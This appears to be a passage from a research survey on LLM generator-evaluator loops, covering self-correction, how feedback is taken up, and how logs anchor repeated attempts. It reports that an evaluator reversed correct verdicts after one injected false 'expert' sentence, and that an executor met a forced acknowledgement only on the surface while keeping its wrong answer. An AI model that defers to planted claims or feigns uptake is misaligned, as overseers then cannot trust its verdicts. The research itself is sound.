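Newer models fit this pattern fairly well. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that reviewed their own answers without outside help. One task, SAT, is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. On this task, Mistral Large improved from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Gains on expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam were only 1.2 to 7.0 points. Reviewing turned at most 2.1% of SAT answers from right to wrong, but up to 13.25% on another reasoning benchmark.

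The reviewed answers came from at least two model calls and the baseline from one, so some of the gain might also have come from trying again. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), methods with and without outside resources both improved accuracy, but those with outside resources did so more steadily.

### Fixed checks and their limits

A system can check outside evidence without an LLM. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (Rashno and Zulkernine, 2026) describes a system that names the emotions in short video clips. Separate modules describe the face, the voice and the words, and cite the exact video frame, time span or quotation for each observation. An LLM evaluator, the critic, reads the draft answer and these observations and can request one revision. The system also uses fixed rules to check the observations against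 the recording. For example, it checks that a cited frame contains a face, and it measures the pitch again to see whether the reported figure is within 15%.

Rashno and Zulkernine removed one component at a time and tested the system on 480 clips. The model was InternVL2.5-38B.

| System | F-score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 61.2 | |
| Without the critic | 60.7 | −0.5 |
| Without the fixed rules | 60.3 | −0.9 |
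| Without the check that evidence supports the claims | 60.0 | −1.2 |
| Without retesting changes to the prompts | 58.2 | −3.0 |

The critic and the fixed rules do different jobs, so these results don't show that the rules are almost twice as useful. The critic reviews drafts without knowing the right answer. The rules examine only answers that human labels have already shown to be wrong, to find out which module's prompt needs repair. The difference of 0.4 points on 480 clips could also be due to chance.

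Fixed checks also contain mistakes. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of the official checks in several agent benchmarks. In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, the checks for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution after the auditors had removed part of it. In Agents' Last Exam, the checks for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. An evaluator that ran these checks faithfully would pass their errors to the generator, which would have little reason to doubt them.

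An evaluator can also gather good evidence and then ignore it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four models tools to inspect an agent's finished work. They then added one false sentence to the prompt, saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the trajectory and reached the opposite verdict. Depending on the model and the dataset, this overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it. In one case, the evaluator confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly, then failed the work anyway. In 67% and 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the evaluator likewise stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert.

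The generator's "All 12 tests pass" carries less authority than an expert's verdict, and the false sentence had only about half as much effect in the middle of the trajectory as in the main instructions. But in a related test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, assertions attributed to an earlier LLM evaluator also had a substantial effect, and a shared log contains many of these. Separate logs may therefore be useful even when the evaluator runs every test itself, because they keep such claims out of its prompt.

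## How feedback reaches the generator and whether it is used

A correct verdict improves nothing by itself. The evaluator has to detect a real error, its feedback has to change the next candidate (uptake), and the change has to repair the error. Suppose d is the share of wrong candidates that the evaluator flags, u is the share of those flags after which the candidate changes, and r is the share of those changes that produce a right candidate. Then

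share of wrong candidates repaired = d × u × r

If r is 0.5 and an evaluator flags 90% of wrong candidates but has an uptake of 20%, 9% of the wrong candidates are repaired. If another evaluator flags only 60% but has an uptake of 90%, 27% are repaired.

Separate logs may raise d and lower u. In the working-days example, a fresh evaluator has a fair chance of noticing that `< 6` counts Saturdays, because its prompt contains no earlier approval of the test. But its objection arrives as a line or two in the generator's log, next to the claim that `weekday()` gives 6 for Saturday and the approval from round 1. The evaluator's check of the numbering stays in its own log, so the generator could reasonably conclude that the evaluator is mistaken. With a shared log, the generator could read the check, but the evaluator might never have objected.

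### A review pipeline and a shared discussion

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) measures each of these steps on 4,181 competition problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark. It compares two ways of organising the work. Every role used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI.

In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor (the generator) writes the candidate, and a reviewer (the evaluator) approves it or sends it back. The executor receives the reviewer's comments in a separate advice field of the prompt. In the broadcast design, three copies of the model discuss one shared candidate, and each can then approve, reject or revise it. The program submits the candidate only if all three approve.

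In both designs, the agents submit answers to a checker that has the reference solution. After a wrong answer, they receive a hint and can try again, with at most three submissions in total. The designs only roughly match separate and shared logs, because both also keep a short common record of failed answers and revisions, and the broadcast agents have some private notes.

| Step | Measure | Pipeline | Broadcast |
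|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Warnings that were right (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Detection | Wrong candidates flagged (recall) | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Uptake | Right warnings after which the next candidate changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair | Changes that produced a right answer | 15.1% | 30.6% |
| Uptake and repair | Right warnings that led to a right answer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Outcome | Problems solved at the first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |
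| Outcome | Problems solved within three submissions | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was more often right when it objected, but the generator left its next candidate unchanged after two thirds of the correct warnings. A developer who measured only the reviewer's precision would have chosen the pipeline, even though it solved fewer problems.

How often each system acted on warnings explains only part of the difference in repairs. If the pipeline had changed its candidate after 93.5% of correct warnings and still repaired 15.1% of the changed candidates, 14.1% of the warnings would have led to a right answer, about half the broadcast figure. The pipeline's revisions were therefore also less likely to succeed.

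The rules of the broadcast design also make feedback easy to use. In one problem, the agents had to find which values can remain after repeatedly pairing the numbers from 1 to 1,024 and replacing each pair with its difference. The group's candidate answer was the even numbers from 0 to 1,024. One agent proposed stopping at 1,022, the program made that the current candidate, and the group approved it, which was correct. The critic wrote the correction itself, so no separate generator had to accept its advice.

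In the pipeline, a correct warning can arrive too late. One problem asks for the largest starting value that keeps a certain sequence bounded. The executor answered 1, and the reviewer correctly objected twice, the second time proposing √(1 + 2<sup>−2019</sup>). The program still submitted 1. Yang and colleagues present this as a case of neglected feedback, but the pipeline allows only two rounds of review per submission, and the trace shows no executor step after the second objection. The proposed value was also slightly smaller than the right answer, 1 + 2<sup>−2020</sup>, whose square is 1 + 2<sup>−2019</sup> + 2<sup>−4040</sup>. Adopting the proposal would have counted as uptake without repair, because the answer would still have been wrong.

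A version of the pipeline with more rounds of review solved 86.3% of the problems, so a lack of rounds probably explains only a small part of the broadcast design's lead. The extra rounds also raised the share of false alarms that turned a right answer into a wrong one, from 8.3% to 18.3%.

High uptake of feedback does harm when the evaluator is wrong. After a false alarm, the answer changed in 19.9% of cases in the pipeline and 64.8% in the broadcast design. Right answers stayed right after false alarms 92.1% of the time in the pipeline and 70.8% in the broadcast design. The broadcast agents therefore seem to have been more likely to change their answer after any objection, right or wrong.

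This nearly cancels the advantage in repairs. By the study's count, review before submission raised the share of correct candidates by 5.8 percentage points in the pipeline and 6.7 in the broadcast design, where each agent can propose an answer before the group settles on one. The broadcast design solved 5.8 percentage points more of the problems at the first submission, so much of that lead probably came from better candidates before any review.

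A smaller test with Gemma 3 27B, on 835 of the problems, gives another reason not to treat uptake as a measure of overall quality. As before, the pipeline's review steps had higher precision than the broadcast design's (88.1% against 72.2%) and much lower uptake (9.2% against 74.2%). But this time the pipeline solved more problems, 65.6% against 58.7%. A single agent with several tries solved 60.5%, slightly more than the broadcast design.

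Yang and colleagues warn that they compared whole protocols. The two designs differ in their prompts, memory, discussion and approval rules, and the broadcast design used about 50% more tokens. The study is good evidence that precision and uptake do not always go together, but much weaker evidence that sharing a log raises uptake.

### Changing how the pipeline delivers feedback

Two further experiments changed only how the reviewer's comments reached the executor. In one, the executor had to begin its reply with a sentence such as "I acknowledge that the reviewer noted ...". In the other, the program put the comments directly into the executor's main working context, together with the current candidate.

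| Version of the pipeline | Problems solved | Uptake of right warnings | Wrong first candidates left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.2% | 33.6% | 48.8% |
| Forced acknowledgement | 82.5% | 17.5% or 20.0% | 79.2% |
| Feedback in the working context | 86.3% | 22.7% or 24.7% | 69.8% |

The paper's main text and appendix give different uptake figures for the two new versions, though the order is the same. The last column counts every wrong candidate submitted unchanged, including some the reviewer had approved.

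Requiring the executor to write an acknowledgement backfired. Yang and colleagues suggest that the executor could easily comply by writing the extra sentence and then repeating its old answer. They don't claim that every form of acknowledgement would fail this way.

Putting the feedback in the working context did better than forced acknowledgement on every measure in the table, and Yang and colleagues rely mainly on that comparison when they suggest that more direct feedback improves uptake. But compared with the original pipeline, this version solved 1.1 points more problems and had a lower uptake. They think it may have solved some easier problems before the reviewer had anything to flag, which would leave harder cases in the uptake figure. That is possible, but it means we can't tell whether moving the feedback made the executor more likely to use it.

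### How specific feedback has to be

For *CriticGEC*, Chang, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the generator fixed and varied the feedback. The generator, Qwen3-8B, corrected the grammar of Chinese sentences and could revise each correction once. The score, F0.5, is like F1 but gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

| Evaluator and feedback | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
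|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.73 | 11.53 | 19.03 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 20.37 | 8.42 | 15.87 |
| Trained evaluator, verdict only | 20.05 | 14.12 | 18.50 |
| Trained evaluator, full critique | 47.62 | 42.22 | 46.44 |

The last two rows make an unusually clean comparison because both use the same trained evaluator. The score is 28 points higher when the generator reads the whole critique than when it reads only "Incorrect; please try again" or that the answer is correct. The untrained evaluator made the corrections worse than having no evaluator, so a critique from a poor evaluator can do harm.

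A full critique locates an error, explains what is wrong and suggests new wording. In one training example, the candidate wrongly describes a policy as sufficient for some result instead of necessary, and the critique supplies the Chinese equivalent of "only if". The generator has little left to do except copy the phrase, so the experiment doesn't show how much the location alone would help.

The critique also gave the generator knowledge it lacked. The evaluator had trained on 253,223 critiques of sentences from grammar collections that included the benchmark's own training set, while the generator had no such training. When Chang and colleagues used a generator trained on sentences from the same sources, feedback raised its score from 52.48 to 54.46, a gain of 2 points rather than the original 27. Much of the original gain probably came from the evaluator passing on what it had learned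 about the benchmark's corrections.

Chang and colleagues kept a critique in the training data only if it led a Qwen3-8B generator to the exact reference correction. This is a sensible way to train an evaluator for a loop, since an accurate critique can still be useless to the model that has to act on it.

The evaluator receives only the original sentence and the current correction, with no log of earlier rounds, which sometimes caused problems when the loop ran for more rounds. For one sentence, its feedback kept switching between two acceptable phrases, equivalent to "a foundation for" and "a safeguard for", each time recommending the one the generator had just removed. Chang and colleagues note that tracking earlier revisions could prevent this. A log of the evaluator's own feedback might be enough, without the generator's reasoning.

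### Older results that seem to disagree

Specific feedback also scored highest in Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), but its advantage varied widely by task. The paper compared it with generic feedback and no feedback on three tasks. When ChatGPT had to make programs faster, it scored 27.5 with specific feedback, 26.0 with generic feedback and 24.8 with none. When it had to reverse the sentiment of a text, the scores were 43.2, 31.2 and 0. For faster programs, the generic comment "Improve the efficiency of the code" already contained much of the information the generator needed.

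Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested whether models can find an error separately from whether they can correct it once they know where it is. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, and had the first mistake in each, if any, marked, mostly by people. In one solution, the model dropped the word "hypochlorite" while sorting four words alphabetically. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, identified the first mistake, or the absence of one, in only 52.9% of cases. When the program supplied the location of the mistake and PaLM 2 redid the solution from that step, performance rose on all five kinds of task.

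This method also avoids much of the problem of models not using feedback. The program itself returns to the step with the error, so the model can't simply acknowledge the error and keep its solution. Later models still struggled to find the first wrong step in students' solutions, even when given a correct solution (*LLMs cannot spot math errors*, 2025).

In planning tasks, detail mattered less. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) tested GPT-4 with feedback from a program that checks plans reliably. Without feedback, 40 of 100 plans were valid. When GPT-4 was told only whether its plan was valid and could try again, it solved 37 of 50 problems (74%). It solved 43 of 50 (86%) when the feedback included the first error, and the same number when it included all of them. With so few problems, the difference between 37 and 43 could be chance.

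*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) extended the test to graph colouring and the Game of 24. More detailed feedback lowered performance in two of the three tasks. Asking GPT-4 the same question again without feedback improved results about as much as giving it feedback, as long as a reliable checker picked out a correct answer.

The number of attempts can explain some of this disagreement. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, independently of the others. After 15 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8<sup>15</sup>, or 96%, and a perfect checker will identify any that are right, so detailed feedback can add very little. In the grammar test, by contrast, the generator could revise only once, and "please try again" contained no information about what to change.

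It also matters whether the generator edits its old answer or starts again. *VerifiAgent* (2025) tested both approaches with three levels of detail in the feedback, on maths (MATH), logic (ProverQA) and everyday reasoning (StrategyQA). The table shows the accuracy.

| Method and feedback | MATH | ProverQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New solution, verdict only | 69.7% | 76.0% | 84.3% |
| New solution, with the reason | 74.9% | 77.0% | 85.6% |
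| New solution, with the reason and a suggested fix | 73.4% | 77.6% | 86.0% |
| Edited solution, verdict only | 71.7% | 77.3% | 84.7% |
| Edited solution, with the reason | 72.3% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| Edited solution, with the reason and a suggested fix | 72.6% | 74.3% | 83.8% |

Detailed feedback helped on all three tasks when the model wrote a new solution. When the model edited its old solution, detailed feedback helped slightly in maths and hurt on the other two tasks. Many of these differences are only about a point and may be noise, but the pattern suggests that developers should test feedback together with how the generator receives it. A generator that starts again can use the reason for the failure without building on its earlier mistakes.

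We expect targeted feedback to help most when it is correct, when it contains information the generator couldn't easily work out, and when the generator has few attempts. This fits most of the results above, though no experiment has varied all three factors on the same task.

### When correct feedback does not help

Generators don't always reach the right answer, even with very good feedback and many attempts. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer to each problem, and the full solution where one existed. GPT-4.1 mini then wrote feedback on what was wrong with the generator's attempt, and a filter removed the final answer from that feedback. The generator could revise up to ten times, with all its earlier answers and the feedback in its prompt. The generators were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking.

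Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared this with the accuracy the generator would reach if it used all the correct feedback. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below that level on competition maths (AIME 2024) and 3% to 8% below it on expert-level science questions (GPQA).

Detailed feedback helped here. After ten rounds, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73% of the AIME problems with detailed feedback and about 47% with a bare verdict. Its attempts weren't independent, which may explain the apparent conflict with the planning results. The model had plenty of tries and a reliable verdict in both cases. But on multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same one or two wrong options over several rounds, when eliminating rejected options would soon have led them to the right one.

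Jiang and colleagues then had a model, o4-mini, sort by cause the problems that Claude 3.7 had still not solved after ten rounds. On the four benchmarks they examined, the main cause in 62.8% to 100% of cases was Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Most of the rest came from faults in the feedback. People who checked a sample agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time.

The high percentages describe only the hardest cases, because problems solved with the feedback had already left the sample. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so its 100% figure comes from very few cases. The selection of hard cases also helps explain why Madaan and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In the 35 Self-Refine failures they examined, the feedback gave the wrong location in 33% and an unsuitable fix in 61%, while the model misapplied good feedback in only 6%. The generator therefore had few chances to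 ignore good feedback.

Jiang and colleagues could not find out why the models resisted the feedback. Neither the models' confidence in their first answers, nor their familiarity with the subject, nor the number of reasoning steps predicted it. Different models got stuck on different questions. Sampling 25 answers and discarding any that the model had already tried improved the results, but they still fell short of the ceiling. The log may be one cause, since by the tenth round the prompt contains nine of the model's own wrong answers. A test that kept the feedback but removed the old answers would help settle this.

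These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at using feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), two models revised faulty responses with and without a user's comments. On 1,000 natural examples, the larger model resolved 70% of the problems without the comments and 89% with them, while the smaller model went from 26% to 53%. So the comments contained something the models had missed. The smaller model gained more from them, but even with them it failed to resolve almost half of the problems.

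### GANDR, a loop that rarely reads its critic

Sometimes feedback has no effect because the program never uses it. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from September 2026 that answers legal questions with citations. A Drafter writes the answer. A Critic, which uses the same model in a separate context, reads the question, the source passages and the draft, but none of the Drafter's reasoning. It checks each claim against the cited passage and recommends accepting or rewriting the draft.

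On the main path, the program does not read that recommendation. It runs a simple format check, and if the draft passes in the first round, the program returns it. The Critic's findings go into a record for the user. In outline:

```
draft = drafter(question, passages)
audit = critic(question, passages, draft)
save audit for the user
if format_check(draft) passes:
    return draft
otherwise:
    ask for a rewrite, up to the round limit
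```

Of 925 runs, 912 (98.6%) ended in the first round. The other 13 used all their rounds without passing. No draft became acceptable through rewriting, so the generator's use of feedback had no effect on the accepted answers.

GANDR still beat its strongest rival, a single model with the same answer format and a list of points to check in its own work. GANDR gave the right conclusion with valid citations on 70.8% of 185 questions, compared with 59.5% for the rival. The separate Critic probably doesn't explain this lead, since it could not have changed the answer in 98.6% of runs. Qian and colleagues attribute the lead to the Drafter's set-up and the rule for accepting drafts. Part of it may come from the Drafter's prompt, which leaves out the rival's self-checking instructions.

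In another version, the program used the audit to decide whether to accept a draft, requiring the Critic to verify at least 95% of its claims. Accuracy fell by 22.7 points to 48.1%. A single unverified claim is enough to fail a draft with fewer than 20 claims, so the program sent almost every draft back, and the answers got worse as the Drafter rewrote them.

The Critic's warnings were fairly accurate, with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.88 on a sample of claims labelled by two people with legal training. But with a strict threshold, even occasional false alarms cause good drafts to be rewritten. In one case, a draft stated that a marketing agreement did not deal with the ownership of intellectual property, and the Critic marked the claim as unsupported because the cited clause was about sharing revenue. It is hard to cite a clause for something a contract leaves out, and Qian and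 colleagues list such claims as a known weakness of the audit. GANDR returned the draft with the warning in its record, where a lawyer could check it.

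## How memory affects the variety of attempts

Even a generator that reads its feedback may return to an old mistake, as some models did in the *Feedback Friction* experiments. Suppose each independent attempt at a task has a 30% chance of success, and a reliable check recognises a correct candidate. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76%. Now suppose that each attempt after the first has a 60% chance of repeating an approach that has already failed. Each later attempt then has a 0.4 × 30%, or 12%, chance of success, and the chance of success within four attempts falls to about 52%. The generator would need ten attempts to get back to 76%.

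Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, derives the general formula. If p<sub>0</sub> is the chance that the first attempt succeeds and p<sub>1</sub> the chance for each later one, then

P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p<sub>0</sub>)(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)<sup>K−1</sup>

A log can raise or lower p<sub>1</sub>. A record of failed attempts may keep the generator from repeating them, but it may also anchor the generator to its first approach, so that every later attempt is a variation on that approach.

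### Measuring variety

Researchers measure variety in several ways, and each misses something.

| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct final answers | Count the different answers among k attempts | Different routes to the same answer |
| Distinct methods | Group the attempts by approach, or compare their structure | Little, but the grouping takes judgement |
| Distance between texts | Compare the words, or numerical representations of meaning (embeddings) | One method in different words |
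| Success within k attempts | Check whether at least one attempt is right | Whether a gain came from variety or from ability |

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same method written in different words. The task was to write a program that decides whether the letters a, b and c, given in any order, can be sorted with at most one swap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first solved this by counting the letters that were out of place. The researchers then showed the models a program that lists the answer for all six possible orders. Claude copied it exactly, while GPT-4.1 reworded a comment and merged two lines, so a count of unique texts would treat GPT-4.1's version as a new solution.

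A count of methods also ignores how often each one occurs. Entropy takes this into account. If p<sub>j</sub> is the share of attempts that use method j, then

H = −Σ p<sub>j</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>j</sub>

Ten attempts split evenly between two methods have an entropy of 1 bit. If nine use one method and one uses the other, the entropy is 0.47 bits.

### How a log anchors the generator

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven reasoning models on problems with no draft in the prompt, or with one or two wrong drafts and an instruction to check them first. The drafts came from the best open models on each task. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models on 13 problems from AIME 2025, a maths competition.

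| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The strongest models' accuracy fell by a few points, while GPT-OSS-20B's fell by almost two thirds. Cheng and colleagues chose problems on which the open models had produced both right and wrong answers, so the losses would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of problems.

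Researchers used the Game of 24 to test whether models reuse drafts they have read. Each arithmetic expression can be represented as a tree, and tree edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one tree into another. For example, the wrong draft (7 + 8 ÷ 8) × 4 = 32 is one change away from the solution (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 = 24. Models' answers were closer to a wrong draft when they had read it than when they had not. Staying close to a draft can help when the solution is only a small change away, as in this example, but accuracy also fell. Qwen3-32B's accuracy dropped from 78% to 43% with one wrong draft and 25% with two.

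Accuracy still dropped on most benchmarks when the model was told that the draft was wrong and warned not to copy it. In a loop, a verdict of "incorrect" may therefore not be enough to stop the rejected candidate from influencing the generator. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy gradually declined, while the accuracy of a majority vote among independent answers steadily improved.

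Correct examples can reduce variety too. Nam and colleagues showed each model a correct program five times as its own earlier reply, then collected 50 new programs for each of five problems. Without the example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written between 3 and 45 different programs per problem. With it, Claude wrote the same program all 50 times on three of the problems, although on another the number of different programs rose from 8 to 16. GPT-4.1 lost variety on four problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro on all five, though their losses were mostly smaller than Claude's. Showing a model the same answer to the same question five times strongly encourages it to repeat that answer, and the conversation contained no feedback. A log of different attempts, with objections to each, would probably reduce variety less.

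In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested which part of the log causes repetition, using six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in most agents. Each model read a failed tool call and its error message. Among four possible next calls, the average probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Most of the effect remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, and the presence of the call's text alone accounted for 83% of the effect. Adding "do not repeat" to the prompt did not help, but replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

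### Starting again without the log

Deleting the failed attempt from the prompt, as Yang recommends, multiplied exact repeats by 2.6 in Gumaan's tests and left task success unchanged. Deletion put the generator back in the situation that had produced the failure, and a model that always picks its most likely reply will then make the same call again. A model that samples its replies at random would repeat itself less often. Gumaan concludes that the prompt should change after a failure, but not by adding the failed call. Reflexion's written lessons fit this advice, as long as they do not quote the failed attempt.

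Yang has little real data in favour of deletion. The coding agent Verdent solved 76.1% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified at the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts in the same context. Three independent attempts would have reached 98.6%. Yang attributes the gap to the log and calculates that a later attempt succeeds only 11.3% of the time. But the problems that remain after a failure are harder than average, which would lower the success rate even with an empty log. USEagent started each attempt afresh and still rose only from 33.2% to 49.5% over five attempts, while independent attempts would have reached 86.7%. The same caution applies to the example at the start of this section, because a generator that always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the others will stay at 30% however often it tries.

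Deleting a coding agent's conversation may still leave old mistakes in its files. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) reports a test with GPT-5.6 Luna on four hard programming problems. After three invalid tool calls in a row, the program deleted the conversation but kept the edited files. The agent succeeded in none of 20 attempts with this reset and one of 20 without it, and the attempts with the reset cost 57% more. The edited files may have anchored the agent much as a log would, or the problems may have been too hard.

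A full restart also discards unfinished work. The same researchers used recorded runs on seven problems to estimate the effect of restarting after every 16 model calls, within a budget of 30. The success rate would rise from 82.9% to 85.1% for Luna but fall from 68.6% to 26.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which often needed more than 16 calls to finish.

### Selected notes and MemBubble

A program can also keep the log and retrieve only a few notes from it. *MemBubble*, a benchmark from October 2026, shows how this affects variety, although its notes concern users' preferences rather than failed attempts. It pairs 1,000 open-ended questions with histories of real conversations. In one conversation, a user might prefer Python for a certain kind of program. The paired question is about which language to use in another setting, where Python is only one of several reasonable choices.

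Six models, including GPT-6 Sol, answered each question ten times with no memory, with the full history, or with notes from one of five memory systems. Another LLM put two answers in the same group if a user who had read one would gain little from the other. The table shows the average change compared with no memory.

| What the model reads | Distinct answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | +1.8% | +2.4% |
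| MemoryOS | −16.5% | −21.8% |
| NaiveRAG | −17.1% | −22.8% |
| MemoryBank | −28.6% | −39.6% |
| A-Mem | −28.7% | −39.9% |
| mem0 | −33.9% | −46.7% |

With notes from a memory system, all ten answers fell into one group for about 34% of the questions, compared with 6% with no memory and 9.5% with the full history. The average for the full history combines different effects across models, as the full history lowered variety in Claude Haiku 4.5's answers and raised it in GLM-5.3-flash's. Asking for varied answers had little effect, as did raising the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, above 1.0.

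The memory systems probably narrowed the answers because they picked out the one relevant preference, which has less influence when it is surrounded by up to 30,000 tokens of other conversation. The loss of variety was generally smaller when the history contained more unrelated conversations. A short lesson might therefore steer a generator more strongly than a long log. This would help if the lesson is right but narrow the search if it is wrong, though a test with lessons about failures could give a different result.

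### Changing the evaluators instead

All of these effects come from what the generator reads, which changes little when the logs are split. The generator still has G<sub>t−1</sub> in its prompt, with all its earlier candidates, and loses only the evaluator's private reasoning. The evaluator's memory affects variety indirectly, through the feedback. An evaluator that remembers earlier candidates can object that a new one is an old idea in different words. Without that memory, it may send the generator back to a version it has already abandoned, as in the grammar test where the feedback kept switching between two phrases.

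*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He et al., 2023) named the generator's side of the problem "degeneration of thought". Once a model has become confident in an answer, reflecting on it produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. In one of the paper's puzzles, the model had to work out how many times a circle turns as it rolls around another circle with three times its radius. The model answered three, reviewed its reasoning and confirmed the answer. The correct answer is four, because going around the larger circle adds a turn.

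Their alternative was a debate in which one agent answers, a second is told to disagree, and a judge decides. On 200 counter-intuitive puzzles, GPT-3.5 scored 27.5% with self-reflection and 37.0% with debate. In a translation task, variety was 19.3 for self-reflection and 49.7 for debate, measured as 100 minus Self-BLEU, a score for the overlap in wording between two versions. Part of that difference arises because the second debater had to disagree. Still, the debaters and the judge all read the same history, so a shared log does not have to reduce variety if the prompts call for disagreement. Without such prompts, the risk of losing variety may be greater. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that larger groups and denser communication made agents agree too early on open-ended tasks.

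Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MAR*, added debate to Reflexion. When they repeated the original experiments, the agent often reproduced the same faulty loop or off-by-one error after reflecting on it. In their version, Multi-Agent Reflexion, three or four critics with different roles, such as a sceptic and a logician, read the failed attempt and debate it for up to two rounds. A judge then condenses the debate into one lesson for the generator's memory. The memory keeps the same form as in Reflexion, and only the source of the lessons changes. Every role used GPT-3.5.

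| Benchmark | No reflection | Reflexion | Multi-Agent Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, questions about Wikipedia | 32.0% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| HumanEval, Python problems | 67.1% | 76.4% | 82.6% |

The gain on HotPotQA is three questions out of 100. On HumanEval, Multi-Agent Reflexion had up to three attempts per problem and Reflexion only two, so the extra attempt may explain some of the gain. The critics also tripled the number of API calls. Ozer and colleagues suggest that varied criticism frees the generator from its first approach. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the study did not measure variety.

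### Several answers from one call

Researchers may also credit debate with variety that comes from the prompts. In *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, Cui, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually give the agents in a group different roles but compare them with a single agent that has none. Cui, Peng and colleagues therefore gave every arrangement the same instructions, the same list of perspectives (such as ethical or political) and the same number of answers. Over four rounds, three models answered 300 open-ended questions, such as what else one can do with a brick. In later rounds, every arrangement had access to earlier answers.

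They measured variety with the Vendi score, which roughly counts how many truly different answers a set contains. It starts from a table of the similarity between every two answers. If λ<sub>i</sub> are the eigenvalues of that table, scaled to add up to 1, then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ<sub>i</sub> ln λ<sub>i</sub>)

Two identical answers score 1, two unrelated answers score 2, and two answers with a similarity of 0.5 score 1.75. The table shows the results and the cost relative to a single call for GPT-4.1 mini with eight answers per round.

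| Arrangement | Score, round 1 | Score, round 4 | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call writes all eight answers | 4.34 | 4.71 | 1 |
| Eight calls in sequence, each with the earlier answers | 3.34 | 3.67 | 5.7 |
| Eight separate calls in parallel | 3.03 | 3.63 | 4.5 |

The single call gave the most varied answers in nearly every comparison and was also the cheapest. Cui and colleagues attribute the variety to each answer being able to build on the earlier ones. Parallel calls can't avoid repeating an idea that another call is generating at the same moment, and the variety of their answers rose most in round 2, when they first had access to each other's answers.

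Reading earlier answers increased variety in Cui and colleagues' experiment and reduced it in Nam and colleagues' experiment, probably because the instructions differed. Cui and colleagues asked for new ideas that did not repeat the earlier ones, while Nam and colleagues simply asked the same question again. A developer could therefore have the generator list several approaches in one call before it tries any, and keep the unused ones for later rounds. But the brick questions have no wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show that this would solve more tasks.

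### When variety only adds wrong candidates

Attempts can be very different and still all be wrong. The experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna produced 38 failed patches, 37 of them with different text. The researchers merged pairs of patches that didn't conflict and tested 19 of the results, but none passed. For each problem, they then gave the agent a clean copy of the code and all the failed patches, labelled as failures. The agent solved none of the four problems in the 12 calls it was allowed, although one of its patches passed 99 of 100 relevant tests.

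A new approach can also be worse than the old one. In one of Ozer and colleagues' Reflexion runs, a function called `double_the_difference` was supposed to sum the squares of the positive odd whole numbers in a list. In its reflection, the agent wrongly concluded from a failed attempt that the function should double the differences between the numbers, and the generator rewrote the whole program to do that.

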